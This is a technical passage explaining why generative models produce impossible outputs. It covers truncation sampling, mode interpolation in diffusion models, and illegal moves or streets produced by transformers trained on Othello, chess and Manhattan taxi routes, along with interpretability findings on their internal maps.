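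The rule assumes that broad predictions contain less noise than narrow ones. The paper calls this "probably the most tenuous assumption" behind the method. Its main defense is that some very broad predictions, such as the word after "The", are based on a very large number of examples. But predictions can also be broad because the model lacks information. For the machine that repeats one unknown digit, the best first prediction gives each of the nine impossible digits a probability of 1/10. Truncation can remove a small amount of noise, but it would not remove these digits, because their probabilities are far above any reasonable cutoff. The mixture account cannot describe them either, since with λ = 0.8 and a vocabulary of 50,000 it gives each impossible word a probability of only about 0.000004.

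Truncation also removes words that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran 5,261 human-written texts from books, Wikipedia and news reports through five open language models. At each position, they checked whether truncation would have removed the word the writer chose.

| Setting | Human choices excluded |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
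| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

A separate analysis of GPT-2 found that nouns, verbs and other content words were affected most. The main cause does not seem to be that the models hadn't seen the texts during training. For a news report from January 2026, after all the models' training data ended, a top-k limit of 10 excluded 24.6% of the tokens with the largest GPT-2 and 14.8% with a newer model, Qwen2-7B. The average for news was 15.7%.

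These losses also compound over a passage. If exclusions were independent, a setting that excludes 3.9% of tokens would leave only about 2% of hundred-token human passages possible. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, so the true figure may be quite different. A truncated model would still have infinite log loss on any passage that contains an excluded token. Truncation therefore works for generating text but can't replace the distribution used to compute the training loss.

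Rules that set a minimum probability for each token excluded fewer human choices than top-p while keeping about as many tokens. In a second analysis, top-p at 0.9 kept an average of 86 tokens per step and excluded 8.8% of human choices. A fixed minimum of 0.0003 kept 91 tokens and excluded 4.2%, and the entropy-dependent rule kept 89 and excluded 5.3%.

The same analysis provides some evidence that the discarded tail is not mostly noise. Top-p at 0.9 removed about 8% of the models' probability, and human writers chose from the removed tokens 8.8% of the time. If the tail had been mostly noise, people would have chosen from it much less often than the models predicted. Like a good estimate of missing mass, the models seem to give the tail about the right total probability, though some of it may be on the wrong words. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the match between totals does not rule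 out errors in individual predictions.

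## Images that fall between two kinds of real image

An image is a long list of brightness values, so another image nearly always lies between any two. A language model, by contrast, cannot output anything halfway between "cat" and "dog", because words are separate items. Real images tend to form clusters, such as photographs of left hands and photographs of right hands. Statisticians call a region where a distribution concentrates its probability a *mode*. An image model can put probability between two modes, where no real image lies.

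### One bell curve fitted to two clusters

Suppose half the data come from a bell curve centered at −3 and half from one centered at +3, each with variance 1. The model is a single bell curve with an adjustable mean and variance. The logarithm of its density is a quadratic function of x, so its average log loss depends only on the mean and variance of the data, and is lowest when the curve matches both. The data have mean 0 and variance 10, with 1 coming from the spread within each cluster and 9 from the clusters' distance from the mean. The curve with the lowest loss is therefore broad and peaks at 0, where data are scarce.

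The table compares this broad curve with a narrow one that matches the right-hand cluster and ignores the left.

| | Real data | Broad curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Variance | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Probability between −1 and 1 | 2.3% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Probability below 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

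Forward KL averages over real data, and half of the data lie around −3. The narrow curve's density there is about 66 million times lower than at its peak, so its loss on those points is huge. The broad curve gives both clusters a reasonable density. It also puts 25% of its probability in the gap, but this increases its loss only by slightly lowering its density elsewhere.

Reverse KL averages log(q/p) over the model's own outputs, where q is the model's density and p is the real density. Almost everywhere the narrow curve produces outputs, its density is twice the real density, so its reverse KL is about log 2, or 0.69 nats. Moving the other cluster further away would not change this. The broad curve often produces values near 0, where its density is 28 times the real density. Even the best curve centered at 0, which is a little narrower than the broad curve, has a reverse KL of 0.84 nats.

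Values near 0 are rare in this example, but not impossible. If the clusters were at −10 and +10, the real probability between −1 and 1 would be about 10^−19, yet the curve with the lowest forward KL would still put 8% there. A model made of two bell curves would match the data exactly and bring both divergences to zero, so the choice between a broad and a narrow curve arises only because a single curve is too simple to fit the data.

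### An early argument against likelihood

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued from this contrast that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for a model meant only to produce realistic samples. People judge such a model by looking at its output. Huszár assumed that a sample looks unnatural if it surprises the viewer, and that viewers have learned the real distribution p from experience. Under these assumptions, a good model should have a low average −log p(x) over its own outputs. A model could achieve this by always producing the single most likely image, so he also rewarded variety, measured by the entropy of q. Subtracting this entropy from the average gives the reverse KL divergence.

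He wrote that forward KL tends to select models that cover every mode "at the cost of placing probability mass where P has none". He thought this explained why language models of the time produced sequences unlike anything in their training data. It also made him skeptical of a popular remedy, scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the real words in the training text with the model's own predictions. He showed that as more words are replaced, the best model under that objective comes to ignore the preceding words and rely on how common each word is at each position.

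Computing reverse KL requires knowing p, so Huszár proposed a variant of adversarial training. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In the ideal case, this training minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both p and q with their average. When the model is too simple, the result is closer to that of minimizing reverse KL than forward KL. Huszár suggested this was why GAN images looked better than those of likelihood-trained models.

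Huszár acknowledged that the choice of direction matters only when the model is too simple to match the data. Since 2015, image networks have become far more flexible, and diffusion models, whose training loss is closely related to likelihood, have become the standard image generators. Yet they still produce hands with six fingers, so training an overly simple model on likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

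### Why a continuous map leaves a bridge

The shape of the noise that a model starts from can also cause outputs between modes. A GAN and a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a model that trains on a bound on the likelihood, both draw random noise, usually from a bell curve in many dimensions, and pass it through a network once to get an image. In both, the network is a continuous function, so a small enough change in the noise produces only a small change in the image. The possible noise values form one connected region, and a continuous function cannot split a connected region into separate pieces. If some noise values produce images in one cluster and others produce images in another, then any path between them includes values that produce images in the gap.

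The amount of probability in the gap depends on how steep the network is. Its *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If the noise and the output are single numbers, the gap is 6 wide and the Lipschitz constant is 10, the noise values that land in the gap must span at least 0.6. If the two clusters get equal shares, this span lies in the middle of the bell curve, where it contains 24% of the probability. The figure falls to 2.4% with a Lipschitz constant of 100 and 0.24% with 1,000, so a steeper network can put less probability in the gap but never none.

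Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a version of this that holds in any number of dimensions. To reproduce two equally common bell-shaped clusters with standard deviation σ and centers a distance d apart, a map needs a Lipschitz constant of at least

σ · exp(d² / 8σ²)

The value is 90 for clusters at −3 and +3 with σ = 1. It rises to about 5 × 10^21 for clusters at −10 and +10, far beyond what the researchers' networks reached.

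The researchers trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 samples from the second pair of clusters. The VAE produced both clusters and many samples in the gap between them. The GAN's network became much steeper and left little in the gap, but it missed parts of the real data. When the researchers capped the GAN's Lipschitz constant at 1, which limited its steepness, it produced mostly one cluster. So a network that is not steep enough has to fill the gap or drop some of the data, and the training objective influences which. The VAE filled the gap, as forward KL would favor, while the GAN dropped data, as reverse KL would favor.

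A diffusion model trained on the same samples did neither.

### How diffusion models work

A *diffusion model* starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Before training, the developer chooses a schedule of noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide an image completely. At each training step, the program adds noise at one of these levels to a real image. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and learns to predict the added noise, with squared error as the loss.

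This teaches the network the *score*, which is the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest, together with the rate at which it rises. If the added noise has variance t and p_t is the distribution of noisy images, the score is the gradient of log p_t(x). It has a convenient formula. Let x̂ be the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x, each weighted by its probability given x. Then

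score = (x̂ − x) / t

The score therefore points from the noisy image towards the average of the plausible clean images. This average is the best prediction under squared error, just as a weighted mixture of hypotheses is the best prediction under log loss. But the average of two real images may not be a real image. This does no harm at high noise levels, because later steps can still move the sample towards one of them.

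To generate an image, the sampler draws random noise and moves it a small step along the score. The network then computes a new score at a slightly lower noise level, and the process repeats, often a thousand times. The original sampler, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at each step. A popular alternative, DDIM, adds none, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. DDIM can also skip steps, which makes it faster.

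### Looking for samples between the modes

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) looked for outputs of diffusion models that lie between modes. They call an output a hallucination if it is impossible, meaning that its true probability density is no higher than a threshold set at zero or a vanishingly small value. They call it *mode interpolation* when the model produces a hallucination at a point θx + (1 − θ)y on the line between two possible outputs, x and y.

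Their simplest dataset was a mixture of three bell curves centered at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from this mixture and drew 100 million samples from it. They counted a sample as a hallucination if it was more than six standard deviations from every center, which the true distribution would produce about once in 500 million draws. The model produced samples throughout the gaps between the curves, but fewer farther from the centers. Training on more data or using more sampling steps reduced the number of hallucinations. When they moved the third curve from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the second.

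They then tried 25 clusters in a square grid, with 100,000 training points. Stray samples appeared again, but only between nearest-neighbor clusters. When the researchers rotated the grid by 45 degrees, the lines of stray samples rotated with it. The model was therefore joining nearby clusters rather than spreading probability everywhere.

Aithal and colleagues had designed these distributions, so they could calculate the true score and compare it with the network's. At low noise levels, the true score jumps between one cluster and the next, but the network's score changed gradually. When they ran the sampler with the true score instead of the network's, no interpolated samples appeared.

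The next dataset consisted of black-and-white images with three columns. Each column had its own shape, which appeared half the time. The first had a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no image contained two copies of the same shape. About 5% of the images generated by a diffusion model contained two copies. They didn't look like pixel averages, which would be two faint overlapping pictures, so the researchers looked at the network's internal representations. There, images with two squares fell between the group with a square near the top and the group with a square near the bottom. This is suggestive, but the researchers used a two-dimensional projection of the representations, which can distort distances.

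Finally, the researchers trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Although every hand in the dataset was complete and clearly visible, the model produced some with missing fingers and some with six to eight. This counts against the common explanation that models draw hands badly because hands in ordinary training photographs are small and partly hidden. The result is weaker evidence for mode interpolation, because the researchers could not check which kinds of real image a seven-fingered hand lies between.

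They also found a way to detect many of the impossible outputs. At each step, the network's output gives an estimate of the final image. This estimate stabilizes well before the end for ordinary samples but keeps changing for samples between modes. They calculated the variance of the estimates over a chosen range of steps and discarded samples with a high variance.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
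|---|---|---|
| Three bell curves | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The test on hands used 88 normal images and 40 with the wrong number of fingers. Filtering at these rates would reduce the share of bad hands from 31% to about 10%. Filtering also helped when each model in a series was trained on the output of the one before. Without filtering, stray samples became training data for the next model, and after 20 rounds the 25 clusters had almost merged.

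### How a smoothed score fills the gap

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out the effect of a smooth score for the smallest possible dataset, the two numbers −1 and +1. The average plausible clean value for a noisy value x is then

x̂ = tanh(x / t)

When t is large, x̂ rises gradually as x increases. When t is 0.01, it climbs from −0.96 to +0.96 as x goes from −0.02 to +0.02, which is almost a jump. Any sample slightly to the right of 0 goes to +1, and any slightly to the left goes to −1.

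Chen found that small networks trained with a penalty on large weights learn a score without this jump. The learned score closely matches the exact score near each training point and follows a straight line in between. Suppose the straight section stops two standard deviations of the remaining noise short of each training point. At t = 0.04 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the section runs from −0.6 to +0.6. In Chen's solution for a sampler that adds no fresh noise, samples in this section spread out evenly to fill the interval from −1 to +1. A sample at 0.3 therefore ends at 0.5, whereas the exact score would have taken it to +1. About 2.3% of noisy samples are in the straight section at t = 0.04, and all of them end between the two training points.

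The mistake adds little to the training loss, because the loss averages the squared error over noisy versions of real data, and at low noise levels almost none of these lie in the gap. In the example, the mean squared error of the smoothed score is 1.6% of the mean square of the exact score at t = 0.04, and this falls to about 0.6% as the noise gets weaker. As with log loss, removing most of the impossible outputs would improve the loss only a little, and a network even slightly biased towards smooth functions will not make that improvement.

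### Why many small steps help

A diffusion sampler without fresh noise is also a continuous map from a connected cloud of noise to images, so Salmona's theorem applies to the sampler as a whole. But the sampler can be much steeper than the network inside it, because the stretching from successive steps multiplies. For clusters at −10 and +10, the sampler needs a steepness of about 5 × 10^21, or e^50. A thousand steps can reach this if each one stretches distances near the midpoint by about 5%. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this repeated use of the network is probably why their diffusion model could separate the clusters even though the network itself was not very steep.

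A smoothed score weakens the stretching. In Chen's example, the exact score sends two points on either side of 0 to opposite ends, however close together they are. From t = 0.04 onwards, the smoothed score multiplies the distance between them by only 1.7. An ordinary network can therefore produce a very thin bridge with diffusion, but the bridge's thickness depends on how accurately the network learns the score in the gap.

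This largely reconciles the two sets of experiments. Both used clusters with centers 20 standard deviations apart, but Salmona and colleagues looked at ordinary histograms, in which a few dozen stray samples per million would be invisible. Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million samples and used a logarithmic scale. Salmona and colleagues did notice a different error: in tests on images of two digits, the diffusion model got the proportions of the two wrong. This error is also hard to detect from the score, because near a well-separated cluster the score depends on the cluster's shape but hardly at all on how common the cluster is.

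### Retests and rival explanations

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness of the score. They also used three bell curves, spaced somewhat closer together relative to their width than Aithal's. Strengthening the penalty on the network's weights or shrinking the training set made the score smoother and put more samples in the gaps. With their standard settings, about 52 samples per million were impossible.

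They also proved a lower limit on the density a model gives a point outside the data. The score is the slope of the log density, so if its size and steepness have upper limits, there is a limit to how fast the density can fall with distance. However, the proof shows only that a steeper score allows a lower density in the gap. A model with a steep but badly fitted score could still put many samples there.

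Their experiments with a new training penalty that discourages flat scores provide more direct evidence. The penalty cut the share of invalid images from 29.5% to 3% for shapes and from 22% to 2% for playing cards. Pictures of chessboards, which a program checked for legal positions, improved less. A model that worked directly on pixels produced illegal boards 71% of the time without the penalty and 56% with it. For a model that worked on compressed images, the figures were 12% and 9%. The choice of model affected legality much more than the penalty did, so smoothing is unlikely to be the main source of the illegal boards. Legality depends on relations between pieces all over the board, which a network can get wrong in other ways.

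Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, dispute that smoothing is necessary. They analyzed samplers that use the exact score for a mixture of bell curves. Late in sampling, each sample moves onto the line between the two nearest modes and then along it. The midpoint repels samples, but only weakly at close range, so a sample that starts close enough to it doesn't reach either mode before sampling ends. DDPM adds fresh noise that can push such a sample away from the midpoint, but DDIM adds none.

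Their experiments support the part about noise. With the same network, trained on a grid of 25 clusters, DDIM produced more samples in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did. The difference remained when they gave DDIM more steps, so it doesn't come from skipping steps. Adding a few noisy steps near the end of DDIM reduced the number of samples in the gaps.

If the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small, both samplers produce the same distribution under mild conditions, as the researchers note. That distribution is the real one, which has almost nothing in the gaps, so samples that stall at the midpoint must be just as rare. The theorem therefore can't explain a noticeable rate of impossible outputs without some error in the score or the steps. The most likely explanation, combining the two papers, is that a smoothed score leaves many more samples near the midpoint and fresh noise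 moves some of them out of the gap.

Hands fit this account less well than clusters do. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built three datasets with strict rules about how many objects an image may contain. Increasing the sampling steps from 25 to 100 reduced wrong counts on their simple synthetic images, but often did not on photographs of hands. They also found that standard measures of image quality correlate only weakly with wrong counts, so a developer who selects models by those measures could easily miss the problem.

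Later tests of Aithal's detection method gave mixed results. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, used it to discard the 10% of samples with the highest variance. This removed 18% of the hallucinations on Aithal's shapes, 12% on a similar dataset and 9% on hands. These low figures may partly reflect a high rate of hallucination, because discarding 10% of the samples can't remove every hallucination if they make up more than 10%. But discarding samples at random would also have removed about 10% of the hallucinations, so the method did no better than chance on hands.

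Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, got much better results from the variance method on 128 generated hands, after choosing the best range of steps for it. They did better still by estimating the number of independent directions in which each image could change while remaining something the model would produce. Malformed hands had more of these directions than normal ones. They conclude that the model has learned extra ways for a hand to vary, such as in its number of fingers. Their explanation is compatible with mode interpolation, because a bridge between two modes is an extra direction, but it would also cover malformed hands that do not lie between any two kinds of real hand.

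### The same smoothing produces new images

Removing all smoothing would not fix the problem, because a network trained on photographs learns to match the score of its training set, not the true score. Chen points out that a sampler with the exact score of a training set can produce only the training images. An unrestricted model trained by maximum likelihood would do the same. A diffusion model can therefore produce new images only if its network gets that score slightly wrong.

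Chen's analysis shows why a smooth error can be useful. If the training points all lie on a line in a high-dimensional space, smoothing spreads samples along the line, but they still collapse onto it from every other direction. The new samples are valid if the real data fill the line. For training points on a circle, the network produced samples along nearly straight lines between neighboring points. These samples form a polygon, which is slightly off the circle but gets closer to it as the number of training points grows. Stopping the sampler early would instead leave noise in every direction.

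More smoothing can also reduce copying. In one experiment from *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a standard model produced 128 near-copies of training images in 1,000 samples. Versions with a deliberately smoother score produced 4 to 11.

Filling a gap between real images is a mistake when the images in the gap are impossible. Triaridis and colleagues give the example of hands. Images between two skin tones are valid new hands, while images between two finger positions may have the wrong number of fingers. Some malformed hands have a recognizable origin, such as a hand with two thumbs, which lies between the backs of a left and a right hand, but a hand with five fingers and no thumb does not. If a training set has no images between the two skin tones or between the two finger positions, the network has no direct evidence about which gap contains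 valid hands. The learner with 40 unseen real outputs and 900 impossible ones had the same difficulty.

Triaridis and colleagues supplied the missing information by choosing classes whose mixtures are usually wrong, such as triangles and squares in a dataset where each image has only one kind of shape. At every step, a classifier picked the class that best matched the current noisy image, and the sampler moved the image further towards that class. This sharpened the score between classes without changing it in unrelated directions, such as the position of a shape. The method removed 74% of the hallucinations in that dataset and 45% of those in images of hands.

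Researchers disagree about how much the method reduces variety. Triaridis and colleagues report that their method did not significantly reduce recall, which measures how much of the real variety a model covers, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Bhosale and colleagues note that the method's recall is 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their own, and take this as a sign that it leaves out some kinds of real image. The two figures come from different underlying models, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to the guidance.

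## Illegal Othello moves and streets that Manhattan does not have

Unlike malformed hands, illegal game moves and nonexistent streets are easy to detect with a program. Researchers can also choose which legal sequences to train a model on, then see how it behaves on kinds of sequences that were rare or absent in training.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color. Four discs occupy the center at the start, so a full game can be written as a list of 60 squares. A player who sees only this list has to work out the color of every disc from the moves so far to find the legal moves.

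Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer to predict the next move in an Othello game from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. One dataset contained about 140,500 championship games, four fifths of which were used for training. The other, which they called synthetic, contained 20 million training games of random legal moves. They then checked whether the model's most probable next move was legal at each step of held-out games of the same kind.

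| Training data | Illegal top choices |
|---|---|
| None | 93.29% |
| Championship games | 5.17% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% |
| Synthetic games, with a quarter of the game tree removed | 0.02% |

For the last row, the researchers trained the model on 20 million games that began with only three of the four possible first moves. The model had never seen the test sequences, so a table of counts would have had no data on them, yet the model's top choice was almost always legal.

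The model could do this because it had learned to compute something like the board. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activations. The best error rate was 1.7% for the synthetic model and 9.4% for the championship model, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. They also edited the synthetic model's activations so that the classifier read a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position when scored against it, compared with 2.68 without the edit. A model that computes the board can apply the same rules to sequences far from any in its training data.

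### The number of games and the kind of games

The synthetic model had about 180 times as many training games as the championship model. Its games were also more varied, because tournament players avoid most legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of games from both collections and tested each on the same kind of games it was trained on. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of their variety. The table gives the range of illegal top choices for the seven models without earlier training on language.

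| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.9–49.8% | 35.6–73.6% |
| 20,000 | 4.8–17.7% | 23.7–37.8% |
| About 113,000 | 3.6–5.7% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6–21.2% |
| 2 million | – | 7.7–16.3% |
| About 23.8 million | – | below 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven models chose illegal moves less often if the games came from championships than if they were synthetic. Even after 2 million synthetic games, their error rates were higher than after 113,000 championship games. So Li's championship model did worse because it was trained on fewer games, not because championship play is narrow. Narrow play seems to have helped in this test, probably because tournament players repeat openings and favor certain moves, which makes held-out games resemble the training games.

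In the last step of the synthetic column, the data grew twelvefold and the error rate fell by a surprisingly large factor of at least 77. One plausible explanation is that the networks went from using rough correlations to computing the board reliably, although a larger dataset may also have meant more training steps.

A model trained on a narrow range of play can make more illegal moves when a game becomes unfamiliar. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Li's two models play whole games but replaced some of their moves with random legal ones. With 1% of moves replaced, only 66% of the championship model's games were legal throughout, and with 10% replaced, only 5% were. The synthetic model stayed at 97% or above. At a 1% replacement rate, 55% of 60-move games have no replacements, so one or two replacements must have led to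 an illegal move in roughly three quarters of the games that had them.

A randomly chosen legal move in Othello may be one that a tournament player would make less than once in a million games. The training data therefore contain almost no examples of play after such a move, so log loss barely constrains what the model predicts next. Comparing the tournament model with the synthetic one doesn't show how much of the failure comes from narrow play, because the synthetic model also had far more data.

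When training data is sparse, a model can break some rules much more often than others. In *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020) turned about 23,000 chess games into English sentences, trained GPT-2 on them, and checked each generated move against the movement rules for its piece. With the full text of about 800,000 lines, the average rate of illegal moves across the six kinds of piece was 0.47%. With 50,000 lines, it was 22%. The rate for bishops rose from 0.35% to 63%, while the rate for rooks stayed at about 0.1%. The researchers suggested that bishop moves are a harder pattern because both the row and the column change.

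### A legal top choice can hide illegal probability

Li and colleagues counted only the most probable move, as did Yuan and Søgaard, so their error rates don't measure off-support mass. Suppose ten of the 60 squares are legal, and a model gives 9% to each of them and 0.2% to each of the other 50. Its top choice is always legal, but its off-support mass is 10%. If that were true at every move, only about one in 560 sampled games of 60 moves would be legal throughout. If the model instead gave 8.9% to each legal square and 11% to a single illegal one, its off-support mass would rise only to 11%, but its top choice would always be illegal.

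A good score on real games also doesn't guarantee good results when a model continues from its own moves. Yuan and Søgaard had their models produce two moves in a row. For models trained on all the synthetic games, the error rate rose from below 0.1% to between 2.8% and 5.5%. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of error, the rate for two moves would be only about 0.2%.

Deliberate searches find many more failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 chess models with five adversaries, programs that choose legal moves to provoke an illegal prediction. Models trained on 500,000 games predicted legal moves 94.65% to 96.71% of the time on ordinary test games. But for most of the 24 models, including ones trained on millions of games, at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every trial. Because an adversary searches for positions where the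 model is most likely to fail, its success rate shows that such positions are easy to reach but doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary play.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also used a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides and generated the routes between them by computer. Each training sequence names the origin and destination, lists compass directions such as N or SW, and finishes with an end marker. A direction is legal if a street leaves the current intersection that way. The origin and the directions so far determine the taxi's position, so a perfect predictor would always distinguish legal turns from illegal ones.

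The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of three sets of generated routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each model's most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The researchers then forced the models to take random legal detours.

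| Training routes | Number of routes | Valid rides, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 100% | 74% |

These results separate the effects of variety and volume in training data better than the Othello games do. The noisy-path model trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but they were of the same narrow kind, and it handled detours no better. The random-walk model did handle detours better. It had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the noisy-path model and processed less training text in total, because the researchers went through the noisy-path model's smaller dataset five times.

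A process that generates only shortest paths never makes a detour, so a legal turn off the shortest path is an impossible output of that process, even though the street exists. The model's predictions after such a turn don't affect its expected training loss. It can therefore match its data perfectly and still, after a detour, route a taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

### Good next moves from a model that knows nothing

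Vafa and colleagues used a version of Connect-4 to show why checking whether single moves are legal is a weak test of what a model has learned. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone already has four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has learned nothing about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, every column has room in more than 99% of possible positions, so any move the model makes there is legal.

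A whole game from this model is legal only if each column receives exactly 1,000 of the 7,000 discs, which has a chance of about one in 94 billion. The model treats all positions alike, but this mistake cannot cause an illegal move until a column fills up, which usually happens only in the last few hundred moves.

The researchers proved that a model has recovered the rules completely if, after every possible sequence, it allows exactly the legal next moves. But the Connect-4 example shows that a model can be nearly right about next moves without being nearly right about whole sequences, so the researchers designed tests that use longer continuations.

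Their *compression* test takes two routes of the same length that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route and check whether the model gives each turn in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair passes only if every turn does. The shortest-path model passed on 10% of pairs, the noisy-path model on 5% and the random-walk model on 50%. When the researchers tested only one turn ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%.

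Their *distinction* test checks whether a model allows different continuations from different places. The random-walk model scored almost perfectly, but the other two models detected only 20% and 24% of the continuations that are possible from one place but not from the other.

These scores measure inconsistency, not how much probability the model gives to impossible outputs. A pair can fail the compression test because the model gives a legal turn slightly less than 1%, even if it gives illegal turns almost no probability.

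### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues made the mistakes visible by drawing the map that a model's rides imply. They sampled 6,400 rides from the model between randomly chosen intersections. A program followed each ride, using a real street wherever one fitted and inventing one where none did. It chose each invented street so that as many of the following turns as possible would make sense.

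The random-walk model's map contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. As a check, the researchers altered random turns in correct rides at the model's error rate. The map from these rides looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that occasional errors in copying a correct map did not fully explain the model's map. They wrote that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

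Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion for the random-walk model. They found an accurate map inside the network, and argue that the model produces illegal turns because it sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on that map.

This could also explain why the altered rides made a better-looking map. An altered turn is a single mistake in a ride that otherwise follows real streets. A model that loses track of its location may keep giving directions for the wrong intersection, and the program would then have to add several nonexistent streets to the map because of one mistake.

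### Finding the map inside the model

At each step, every layer of this network produces a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged these lists over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. They call the resulting direction in 1,600-dimensional space the intersection's *feature*. They then estimated the taxi's position by finding the feature that best matched the current list. For 99.6% of intersections, this estimate was correct on at least 90% of visits.

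They next tested whether the model uses these features. They chose two intersections that were each one turn away from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the network's activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they added the feature of a random intersection instead.

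The features also encode which turns are legal. When the researchers passed an intersection's average activations directly to the network's output stage, it produced the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. The evidence that the model represents where each street leads is weaker. At intersections left out of its training, a simple classifier predicted the next intersection correctly for 89.2% of legal turns. The researchers describe the map as "highly faithful", which fits the legal turns better than the connections between intersections.

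The model works out the taxi's position by updating the positions it computed at recent steps, rather than starting again from the whole list of turns. Erasing those earlier positions reduced the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. A separate part of the network represents the compass direction of the destination. Without this part, the model reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%, but at least 99.5% of its turns were still legal.

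### How overlapping features lead to illegal turns

The network fits 4,516 intersection features into a small part of its space. About 244 dimensions contain 90% of their variation, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another. Activity that points towards one intersection therefore also points partly towards others, an overlap researchers call *superposition*.

A little geometry shows how it can cause mistakes. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let c be the cosine of the angle between its feature and the feature of a wrong intersection. The cosine is 1 if the features point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The signal for the wrong intersection is

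wc + noise,

where the noise is whatever other activity happens to point towards the wrong feature. The wrong intersection has the stronger signal when

noise > w(1 − c).

If w is 500 and c is 0.65, the noise must exceed 175. If w falls to 250, noise of 88 is enough. For a nearly unrelated intersection, with c = 0.08, the noise must exceed 460 when w is 500 but only 157 when w is 171. So as the true signal weakens, the model can confuse the taxi's position with less similar intersections.

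Most confusions between intersections do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. When the model confuses two of these, its next turn is legal at both, and the earlier positions in its activations usually help it recover the correct location. An illegal turn becomes likely when the two intersections are less similar. In a typical case, they share only a third of their legal turns.

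In Vafa's original test, 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn, or about 0.15% of turns if a typical ride lasts 60 turns. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test on 20,000 rides, sampling each turn from the model's full distribution, and classified the 1,681 illegal turns by what the network was doing just before each one.

| State of the network before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed by clearing the noise |
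|---|---|---|
| A nearly unrelated intersection had the strongest signal | 28.7% | 63% |
| A partly similar intersection had the strongest signal | 24.7% | 80% |
| The true intersection had the strongest signal, but others still raised illegal turns | 23.9% | 90% |
| A feature that promotes stopping was active, with a lot of noise | 16.2% | 74% |
| Illegal turns had a total probability below 0.1% | 6.0% | – |
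| Unexplained | 0.5% | – |

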